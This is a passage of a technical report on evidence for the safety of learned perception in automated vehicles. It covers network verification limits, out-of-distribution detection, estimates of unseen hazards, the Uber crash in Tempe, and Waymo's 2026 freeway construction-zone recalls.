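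Each unit that could be on (positive) or off (zero) within the range may require a split, which can double the number of cases. With 50 such units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need more than 35 years. Good verifiers discard most combinations early, as in the small example, where the case with both units on never needs to be checked.

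No known method avoids this growth for every network. Wäschle and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but the problem is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case.

One of these problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each linking three variables. A ReLU unit can represent one condition. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" can be represented by ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up the outputs of these units for all the conditions and use other units to reject fractional inputs. Some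 input then makes the sum zero exactly when the conditions have a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve every 3-SAT problem fast. This result concerns the worst case, however, and many networks that engineers care about are easier to verify.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verification tools have compared them every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. It had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with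 a counterexample.

The figure is 94%, but participants voted on which benchmarks to include, so it is not a success rate for networks in general. The individual benchmarks are more informative.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems the best tool settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
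| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classification of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Verification has progressed most for the aircraft networks. It originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within its 116-second limit.

The number of varying inputs seems to matter at least as much as the size of the network. In the third benchmark, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Only the distance and four numbers describing the surroundings vary. This is an attractive way to define realistic changes, but a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may exclude cases such as a trailer with its lights off.

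Two other benchmarks are closer to road perception. One uses traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters and images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. It has three test images for each of three networks, so a perfect score would establish robustness around only nine photographs. The other uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2, with a much smaller core network and images of 52 × 52 pixels. Each image has 8,112 input values, while a full-HD colour frame has about 6.2 million, and an automated vehicle has several cameras.

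Verifiers can also handle only small changes. A benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between two frames at 30 frames per second. A proof for movements as small as the robot's is therefore far from enough to rule out the flicker in the pedestrian example.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers built to withstand a change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer robust for 66.0%. When the same design was built to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Losing that much ordinary accuracy would be hard to justify in a pedestrian detector.

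The verifiers also need checking. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave one. The organisers can catch a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample, but otherwise it may go unnoticed. They therefore include problems with known answers and want tools to eventually produce proofs that others can check.

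Rueß and Burton (2022) wrote in *Safe AI* that exact verification typically did not scale to real-world networks with millions of neurons. The competition results have weakened that judgement for some networks with millions of parameters, but not for a car's full perception system. Rueß and Burton also objected that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the network, while the vehicle's computer rounds its numbers, and this still holds. The rounding error is usually tiny, but it can change the result close to a decision boundary.

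### Evidence for this class

For perception, most of the evidence has to come from perturbation tests, which slightly alter familiar images, as described earlier. Besides shadows, testers can vary brightness, blur and noise in small steps. The pixel arithmetic shows that random changes are not enough, so testers also need search methods that look for the most damaging change within a given limit. Rueß and Burton caution that finding no failure in such a search does not give an explicit level of confidence that none exists.

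Choosing the tests is difficult because there are so many combinations of conditions. Ten conditions, such as rain and low sun, with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Rueß and Burton describe a method that covers every combination of settings for a few conditions at a time. For pairs of conditions there are only 405 combinations, and each test covers 45 of them. Testing pairs is manageable but may miss a failure that needs three conditions together. They rate neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's units the tests have activated, less highly because one test can be enough to satisfy it.

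Testers should check stability over time separately, on continuous video with the tracker and any memory running. The useful measure is the longest gap in detection rather than the average miss rate. Testers can compare this gap with the longest the vehicle can tolerate, which was just under three seconds in the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. They should also measure how long false detections last, since a phantom pedestrian that may have no effect for one frame may trigger hard braking if it lasts for a second.

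Proofs are realistic for small controllers with few inputs. In the control benchmark in the table, verifiers must show that a system respects its constraints throughout a bounded range of states, not just near recorded examples. Verifiers found counterexamples for half of the 12 problems, and finding these before deployment is also useful. A developer with a learned clutch or braking controller of similar size would need a good reason not to attempt such a proof.

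The remaining option is a conventional monitor, which does not require engineers to understand the network. Rueß and Burton describe the *Simplex* architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally drives the vehicle and a simpler controller, already certified as safe, stands by. A decision module monitors the vehicle and switches to the simpler controller if a safety condition is at risk of being violated. The module and the simpler controller do not have to be learned, so engineers can develop them with established methods.

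Wäschle and colleagues doubt that this works for trajectory planning, because there are too many possible trajectories and the problem is too general. That is a stronger objection to writing a conventional planner than to writing a check. Their review describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for safe driving whose designers intended it to be efficient to verify. A monitor can calculate whether a proposed path keeps enough distance from the car ahead without knowing the best path. But it still depends on perception. If the detector has lost the woman at the kerb, the monitor will approve a path through where she is standing, unless another sensor detects her.

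A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would not help much either, because the failures in this class occur on familiar ones. Rueß and Burton note that a measure of distance from the training data indicates no uncertainty for a training image, even if the network gets it wrong.

### A sticker on a sign

A failure caused by a concert sticker on one corner of a stop sign belongs to this class. The classification is not obvious, because the developers may never have seen that sticker, which suggests an unknown object. But the sign is still legible, and testers could have found the failure by placing arbitrary patches on pictures of familiar signs, without having to think of concert stickers.

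The same holds for a pattern that an attacker has designed to mislead the network, although testers would have to search for such patterns because random patches would probably not reveal the failure. A sticker that covers the whole face of the sign is a different case. It removes the information that a driver needs, so a network that reports no stop sign is not overreacting to a small change. The developer then needs evidence that the vehicle can cope with a missing or unreadable sign, and that evidence belongs with changed infrastructure.

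Adversarial stickers also make risk harder to estimate. A fleet operator can measure how often low sun makes its cameras miss a sign and expect a similar rate next year. But the number of stickers depends on what people decide to do, so a million miles without encountering one is only weak evidence that the next million will be free of them.

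## Unknown environments

An unknown environment contains an object or condition that the developers did not list. The vehicle's purpose is fixed, as in the lane-keeping example from *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*.

Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues explain in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020) why a longer list helps only up to a point. To write down an operational design domain (ODD), developers have to separate what matters to the vehicle from what does not. Anything physically possible can happen, so every such division is wrong somewhere. Even on a motorway, where the typical traffic is well known, developers might overlook cyclists because the law bans them there. The vehicle therefore has to cope with some things nobody has tested it against.

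### Objects, conditions and combinations

An unknown object is a thing in the scene, such as a piano that has fallen off a lorry. An unknown condition, such as wildfire ash covering every lane marking, affects the whole scene or the sensors. An unknown combination consists of familiar elements that nobody considered together. Rahmani and colleagues similarly distinguish an edge case, in which one parameter takes an extreme value, from a corner case, in which several ordinary values coincide. Their example of a corner case is moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic, with sudden braking ahead.

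Testers can place an unusual object, such as a piano, on a closed course, but an environmental condition is harder to stage. It may also degrade several sensors at once, so a second sensor gives less protection. Combinations of conditions are the hardest to foresee. Burton and McDermid describe complex interactions between the environment and the state of the system as difficult, if not impossible, to predict.

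Zoox's 2026 recall over heavy smoke probably does not belong in this class, although it concerned an environmental condition. Fires are common in cities, so a good hazard list would include smoke. It seems more likely that developers could have anticipated the condition and that the software did not handle it well enough.

Something can be unknown to the model or to the engineers. It is unknown to the model if the training data contained nothing similar, and unknown to the engineers if it appears in none of their requirements, hazard lists or test plans.

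| | Engineers have thought of it | Engineers have not thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The training data contain it** | A cyclist | A cyclist towing a canoe, whom the cameras happened to record |
| **The training data do not contain it** | A new delivery robot that the developers expect | A piano on the road |

The delivery robot is a *known unknown*, because the developers know what data they lack and can collect it. The piano is an *unknown unknown*, which Burton and McDermid would class as ontological uncertainty. The network may detect the cyclist towing the canoe, but the planner may still cut in behind him and hit the canoe because nobody specified how much room a towed object needs. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data would probably not raise an alarm.

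### Confidence on a closed list

A classifier usually reports a confidence score with each label, and it is tempting to treat low confidence as a sign of an unknown object. The usual calculation makes this unreliable. The network first gives each class a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The confidence values cover only the classes on the developers' list. If the list is pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, the three values add up to 100% whatever is in front of the camera. Abrecht and colleagues call this a "closed world" assumption and warn against reading the values as probabilities that the prediction is correct.

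Suppose the network classifies a pedestrian and then an escaped ostrich. The ostrich matches all three classes less well, so each of its raw scores is 2 lower than the pedestrian's.

| Object | Raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle | Confidence in "pedestrian" | Logarithm of Σ e^z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 4.07 |
| Ostrich | 2, −1, −2 | 94% | 2.07 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. These are the same in both rows, so the network's confidence is the same for the ostrich and the pedestrian. Softmax discards the fact that the ostrich does not closely resemble anything on the list, but the last column retains it.

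Developers can add a class called "other", but the network still has to learn when to use it, and the planner needs a rule for what to do next. Developers can also calibrate the confidence scores, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution, where developers would most need it.

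### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector first computes a score for how closely each input resembles the training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) lists three common choices. The simplest is the highest softmax confidence, which has the weakness just described. Energy scores use the logarithm in the table's last column, with the sign reversed. The third method measures the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and the typical representation of each known class.

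The developer then chooses a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for every input that scores as less familiar than the threshold. With energy scores, a threshold halfway between the pedestrian's score and the ostrich's would separate them. In practice, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects overlap, because some pedestrians wear carnival costumes and some strange objects look ordinary. The detector therefore misses some unknown objects and raises some false alarms at any threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

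In a hypothetical fleet, the vehicles pass a million familiar objects for every 100 unlisted ones:

| Threshold | Unlisted objects caught | Unlisted objects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The sensitive detector gives a false alarm on only 1% of familiar objects, but unknown objects are so rare on the road that 99 of every 100 alarms there would be false. A benchmark with 100 objects of each kind would not reveal this problem, because the detector would catch 95 unknown objects and raise one false alarm. A vehicle that braked hard for every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. A developer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate per mile and what the vehicle does after an alarm. Slowing slightly for 10,000 false alarms may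 be tolerable, even though making an emergency stop for each would not be.

Pal and colleagues observe that many out-of-distribution benchmarks rely on curated collections of outliers, so somebody had to think of each kind of outlier or at least select it. Such a benchmark can test whether a detector responds to objects missing from the training data, but it cannot measure how often a vehicle will encounter something that nobody would have selected. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* similarly argues that studies measuring performance on specific scenarios, such as pedestrians on the road, do too little to explore how models generalise to unseen real examples.

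A vision-language model, such as the one Waymo uses for unusual scenes, describes a scene in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it may identify a piano on the road even though no engineer defined a class for pianos. This is an advantage over the three-class network, but it also makes testing harder, because these models are trained on so many images and so much text that testers can hardly find an object they can be sure is new to the model. Even when the model identifies an object correctly, the planner must still choose a suitable response in time. A convincing comparison would run both kinds of model on the same recorded encounters, at the same false-alarm rate, and count how often each would have led the vehicle to brake or steer early enough. A safety case should give a vision-language model credit for handling unlisted hazards only on evidence of this kind.

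### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) had interpreted her from second to second.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
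| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

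The sensors detected her in good time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Because of two design decisions, the wrong labels led to a wrong prediction of her path. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, so it treated her as a series of new objects with no record of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

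The car could have stopped without identifying the pedestrian. 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within both limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It would have been enough to program the car to treat an unidentified object moving towards its lane as one that might enter it.

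The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second to verify the hazard or let the human operator take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms, so the crash involved the same kind of trade-off as the detector table shows. The operator had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

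Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Unknown or left out

The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but its report contains a good deal of evidence that the woman's crossing was not an unknown situation to the system's developers.

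Uber's software could predict that a person outside a crosswalk would cross the road if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, so somebody had given at least some thought to people crossing there. The median had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, which suggests that some were tempted to, and a brick pattern that looked like a path. In a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of the road, which had no sidewalk, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's test vehicles had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB criticised the company for not adequately managing the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including the failure to predict a pedestrian crossing midblock.

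Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own assessment, and a fix for a crash that engineers have studied in detail is little evidence that the software would handle other cases. It does suggest that the problem could be solved once someone had made it a requirement.

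This kind of event was therefore known but had not been accounted for. Two tests could have revealed the failure before the vehicle went onto public roads: a staged crossing with a bicycle on a closed course, and a stability test of the kind described for non-linear behaviour, since the label changed repeatedly within about a second. The crash is still relevant to unknown environments because, for most of those 5.6 seconds, the system could not reliably identify the object and defaulted to predicting that it would stay out of the way. A test with an unfamiliar object, such as an ostrich, would have revealed the same flaw.

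### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how often the vehicles will meet something new, even though they can't list the unknown unknowns. The method comes from a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, which built on work by Alan Turing. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (2018) applies the idea to software testing, treating each test input as an individual animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

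Suppose a fleet has logged n unusual encounters and the developers have sorted them into types. Some types have occurred many times. Others, known as *singletons*, have occurred exactly once, and f₁ is the number of these. Now take one encounter out of the log at random. Its type is missing from the rest of the log only if it was a singleton, and the probability of that is f₁/n. The next encounter on the road is in much the same position as the one taken out, so

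P(next encounter is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n

The algebra confirms this. If type i has probability pᵢ in each encounter, it is still unseen after n encounters with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is therefore

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A type is a singleton if it occurs in one of the n encounters and in none of the other n − 1. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

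E[f₁/n] = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two expressions differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate is exactly right for a log with one fewer encounter and very slightly too high for the actual log. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias falls as 1/n.

With 120 singletons in 10,000 unusual encounters, the estimate is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. About one in every 83 further unusual encounters will be of a type the fleet has never logged. If each vehicle has an unusual encounter every 500 miles, the fleet will meet a new type roughly every 42,000 miles. The developers can estimate this rate without knowing what the new types will be.

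The estimate also varies by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, which for 10,000 encounters is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. The error is much smaller when the estimate is 1.2%, because the worst case is a log in which a large share of the types were seen only once. A count of 120 such types varies by only about 11 between similar campaigns, or 0.11 percentage points. Very small probabilities are harder to estimate. If the log contains no types seen only once, the estimate is zero, although something unseen almost certainly remains. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator controls the proportional error for every possible distribution, so developers have to assume something about how quickly rare types become rarer.

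### What the estimate assumes and omits

The derivation assumes that the encounters are independent samples from the same conditions the fleet will meet later. Fleet data can easily violate this assumption. If five vehicles pass the same fallen piano, the log contains five pianos and no singleton, and the estimate comes out too low, so the developers should count the five as one encounter. Uber's 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop add up to some 560,000 miles, but they provide little evidence about the next district.

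The estimate also depends on how the developers define a type. If "animal on the road" is one type, the tenth animal is not new, but it may be if horses, deer and ostriches are separate types. Pal and colleagues show this effect with recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. They counted 14 states in 1,533 segments when they distinguished only the activity, 44 in the same segments when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. As the states became finer, more of the data fell into states with few examples. Developers should therefore settle the definitions before they count, preferably so that all encounters of one type call for the same response from the vehicle.

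Pal and colleagues propose a broader measure, the share of future situations that belong to states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They report about 95% for a threshold of five, both for finely divided motion data and for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. These high figures should not worry vehicle developers too much, because they come from other fields and small samples. Pal and colleagues also calculated them from observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, so the 95% covers only states seen one to four times.

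The log omits anything strange that the vehicle fails to detect, so a poor out-of-distribution detector lowers the count and makes the environment look more familiar than it is. People could check for this by reviewing continuous recordings of some stretches of driving.

Most importantly, the estimate does not account for danger. A man in a banana costume on the pavement counts as one new type, the same as a steel cable hanging across the road. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its consequences, which works for states people can describe but not for those nobody has seen. A practical alternative is to apply the same formula only to singletons that could have led to a collision. If 12 of the 120 singletons were in the vehicle's path, the chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new type and in the path is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This figure is less certain because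 it is based on a smaller count.

The German reliability consultancy JHP uses the timing of discoveries instead. Its *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), the final report on its part in a publicly funded project, describes how vehicles record scenarios during a measurement campaign and compare them with a database. New scenarios should become less frequent as the campaign goes on. JHP fits the Crow-AMSAA model to these discoveries. Reliability engineers use this model to track how a product matures during testing. Its usual form is N = λtᵝ, where N is the number of discoveries after t hours, λ sets the scale, and β is below 1 if discoveries are slowing down. The current rate of discovery is βN/t.

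For example, with β = 0.5 and 200 new scenarios in the first 1,000 hours, the rate at 1,000 hours is 0.1 per hour. After 4,000 hours there would be 400 scenarios and a rate of 0.05 per hour, so four times as much driving only halves the rate. The model suits a campaign that records when each discovery was made, but it too depends on consistent definitions, and a move to a new city could make the rate jump.

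### Evidence for this class

Exploration drives have to be open-ended, since a route chosen to exercise known scenarios will mostly produce those scenarios. Developers should vary districts, seasons and hours, and look for surprises in what they record. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a method in which statistical tests pick out lidar scenes that do not fit the expected pattern, and experts then look for explanations. The experts identified new triggering conditions in 33 scenes from the test for missed detections, 65 from the test for hidden objects and 13 from the test for reflections. The paper also notes that a small number of surprising scenes indicates that the test data resemble the training data. An exploration campaign that finds few surprises may therefore have sent the vehicles to the wrong places.

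People outside the development team should carry out a separate hazard analysis. Rahmani and colleagues point out that experts can identify cases that may never appear in crash databases or training data. Comparing the outsiders' list with the developers' also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both groups missed. If the developers list 80 hazards and the outsiders 60, with 40 in common, the outsiders have found half of the developers' hazards. If they also found half of all hazards, there are about 120 in total. The two lists together contain 100, so both groups missed about 20. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently and think differently. Engineers with similar training tend to find and overlook the same hazards, so 20 is probably an underestimate. Firefighters, road workers and wheelchair users would make better outsiders than a second team of perception engineers.

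Neither activity will find everything, so the developers also have to test what the vehicle does when it recognises nothing. Burton and McDermid distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones, and they criticise ISO 21448 for not addressing resilience to unknown triggering conditions. To test unknown objects, outsiders could choose things that are absent from the training data and keep them secret from the developers until the day of the test. Some of these objects should move, change direction or look different from each side, because the system in Tempe failed to handle motion and changing labels. To test unknown conditions, testers could gradually degrade several sensors together and check that the vehicle slows down enough to stop within the distance its sensors still cover. They should also record where it stops,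 because it may block a fire engine.

A safety case can use these results to put an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures instead of giving a complete list of unknowns, which is impossible. In the earlier example, a vehicle has an unusual encounter every 500 miles, and 0.12% of these are both new and in its path, which makes 2.4 such encounters per million miles. If the vehicle responds safely to all of 60 secret test objects, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 5% of objects like them. Multiplying the encounter rate by this failure rate gives at most about 0.12 dangerous failures per million miles, or one every 8 million miles, before allowing for uncertainty in the encounter rate.

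A developer can lower the bound tenfold in two ways. Reducing the rate of new encounters by exploration would take 100 times as much driving if discoveries slow down as in the example with β = 0.5. Reducing the failure rate would take 600 test objects instead of 60, again without a failure. The second option appears to take far less work, but its result holds only if the secret objects, which people had to think of, resemble what vehicles will meet on the road. Recreating the fleet's own singletons, and testing them on a software version that has not yet learned from them, would make the sample depend less on what people can imagine.

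## New, temporary and failed infrastructure

The class *changed infrastructure* covers road changes that happened after developers collected the training data or surveyed the map, but that are of a kind they expect, such as repainted lanes or closed ramps.

How developers can keep up with a change depends on how long it lasts. A new roundabout or sign design is permanent, so survey vehicles can record it and developers can retrain the network on it. The same applies to new types of vehicle, such as electric scooters.

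Temporary changes, such as a coned-off lane or a closed ramp, may end before a survey vehicle arrives. A network can learn to recognise cones, but crews arrange them differently at every site, and the old lane markings usually remain visible. On German roads, yellow temporary lines override the white ones next to them, so a vehicle can follow the wrong lines even if its network detects both sets perfectly.

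When equipment fails, the map still correctly shows what should be there. If a traffic light loses power, the cameras record a housing with no lamp lit, and the vehicle has to work out whether the light is dead or glare is hiding a lit lamp. In many American states, drivers must treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, which would be dangerous at a working signal that is green for the cross traffic. Robotaxis shut down during a power failure in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

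### Distribution shift over time

A network's training data can be written as a joint probability distribution, where x is what the sensors record and y is the correct answer:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Either factor can change after the developers have collected the data. When a city introduces a new stop sign design, P(x) changes because new images appear, but the correct response to a stop sign stays the same. When a city lowers the speed limit on a road and posts the new limit only at the start, P(y | x) changes further along, where the camera images look the same as before but the correct speed is lower.

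An out-of-distribution detector might flag the new sign, since it looks unlike the training data. For the speed limit, the vehicle needs other information, such as an updated map or a stored record of the sign it passed, because the images contain nothing unfamiliar for the detector to flag.

Shift can raise the error rate of a network that nobody has touched. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of the signs of the old design and 20% of the new ones. If new signs make up 2% of all signs after a year, the overall miss rate is

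0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.5%

That is five times the rate at launch. A test on the original recordings would still give 0.1%, however often the developers repeated it.

### Outdated maps

Many automated vehicles carry a high-definition map, which stores the position of lanes, signs and signals far more precisely than a navigation map. It helps the vehicle look for traffic lights in the right part of the image and plan for bends its sensors cannot yet detect. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), sudden changes to a road create differences between a map made in advance and what the sensors detect.

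A simple calculation gives an idea of how often a vehicle might encounter such differences. All the values are illustrative. Suppose 0.001 permanent changes occur per kilometre of road per day, and the developer updates the map every 10 days. The map is then 5 days old on average, so the expected number of unmapped changes on a 30 km trip is

0.001 × 5 × 30 = 0.15

About one trip in seven would include at least one. More frequent updates reduce this number in proportion, but help much less with short closures. The table assumes that eight-hour closures also begin at a rate of 0.001 per kilometre per day, and that each update captures everything on the road at that moment.

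| Time between updates | Unmapped permanent changes per trip | Unmapped eight-hour closures per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.15 | 0.0098 |
| 1 day | 0.015 | 0.0083 |
| 1 hour | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

Changing from ten-day to daily updates removes 90% of the unmapped permanent changes but only about 15% of the unmapped closures, because most closures begin and end between two updates. Daily updates also create a new error, because the third of closures they record would stay on the map for an average of 20 hours after the road had reopened. Only updating at intervals much shorter than the closures solves both problems. A large fleet can approach that on busy roads if its vehicles report what they find, but the first vehicle to reach a closure has no report to rely on.

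An outdated map can also affect how the vehicle interprets its own sensors. Suppose one in 10,000 lane sections that the map shows as open is actually closed. A detector recognises 95% of closures and wrongly reports a closure in 0.1% of open sections. After one report, the probability that the lane is closed is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%

A planner that responds only to probabilities above 50% would drive on, even though the detector was right. A second, independent report would raise the probability to about 99%, but consecutive video frames are far from independent. A car at 65 mph also covers 29 metres every second while it waits for another report.

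The error comes from the 50% threshold as much as from the map. If driving into a work zone at speed is 100 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the vehicle should slow down whenever the probability of a work zone is above about 1%. It can do so long before the probability is high enough to justify changing lanes or leaving the freeway.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering at the company, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo had therefore anticipated these differences, so the later incidents involve changed infrastructure rather than an unknown environment.

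In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. These 13 events appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June for 3,871 vehicles.

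Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that in May his robotaxi passed construction signs and flashing lights and then sped up, with police behind it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). His account fits the defect described in the filing, that vehicles may drive "at speed" in freeway construction zones.

The amended filing of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, describes the remedy. New software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the vehicle slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff help more if a vehicle entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but Bay Area passengers had to wait until about the end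 of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company changed the conditions under which its vehicles could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closures. Three days later, three vehicles drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones. Waymo filed a second recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the system, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 events.

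By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all freeways in the state. It imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two incidents that the DMV cited. On 5 November, three vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a vehicle tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280.

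Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. No map would show this, and there may be no cones or signs. The vehicle has to understand what the officer wants, so this incident is less like the coned lanes than the separate recall over manual traffic control that Waymo filed on the same day as 26E086.

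Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day as the ban. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections are effective. On 30 November the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane recall and keeping its robotaxis off freeways in the meantime.

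### Causes the filings leave open

The first recall attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. These two causes call for different evidence in a safety case. If a vehicle fails to recognise a row of cones, it needs tests on more work zones. More pictures of cones would not help if the vehicle recognises them but drives between them to get away from a merging truck, because the fault is then in how it prioritises hazards.

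According to the filing, the Phoenix vehicles did not recognise the closure signs, but it gives both causes for the seven Bay Area vehicles without separating the events by cause. The field for a description of the cause is blank in both versions. For the second recall, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and planning. The article credits the phrase to the DMV but links to the NHTSA filing.

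The June filing does not mention learned components, though an error in any of the three large learned parts of Waymo's system could have sent a vehicle between the cones. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the training data contained similar closures at night, whether the map or a list of closures already included the Phoenix ramps, or what tests the June software passed before freeway driving resumed. NHTSA's form does not require most of this information, so the omissions are not evidence that Waymo lacks the answers.

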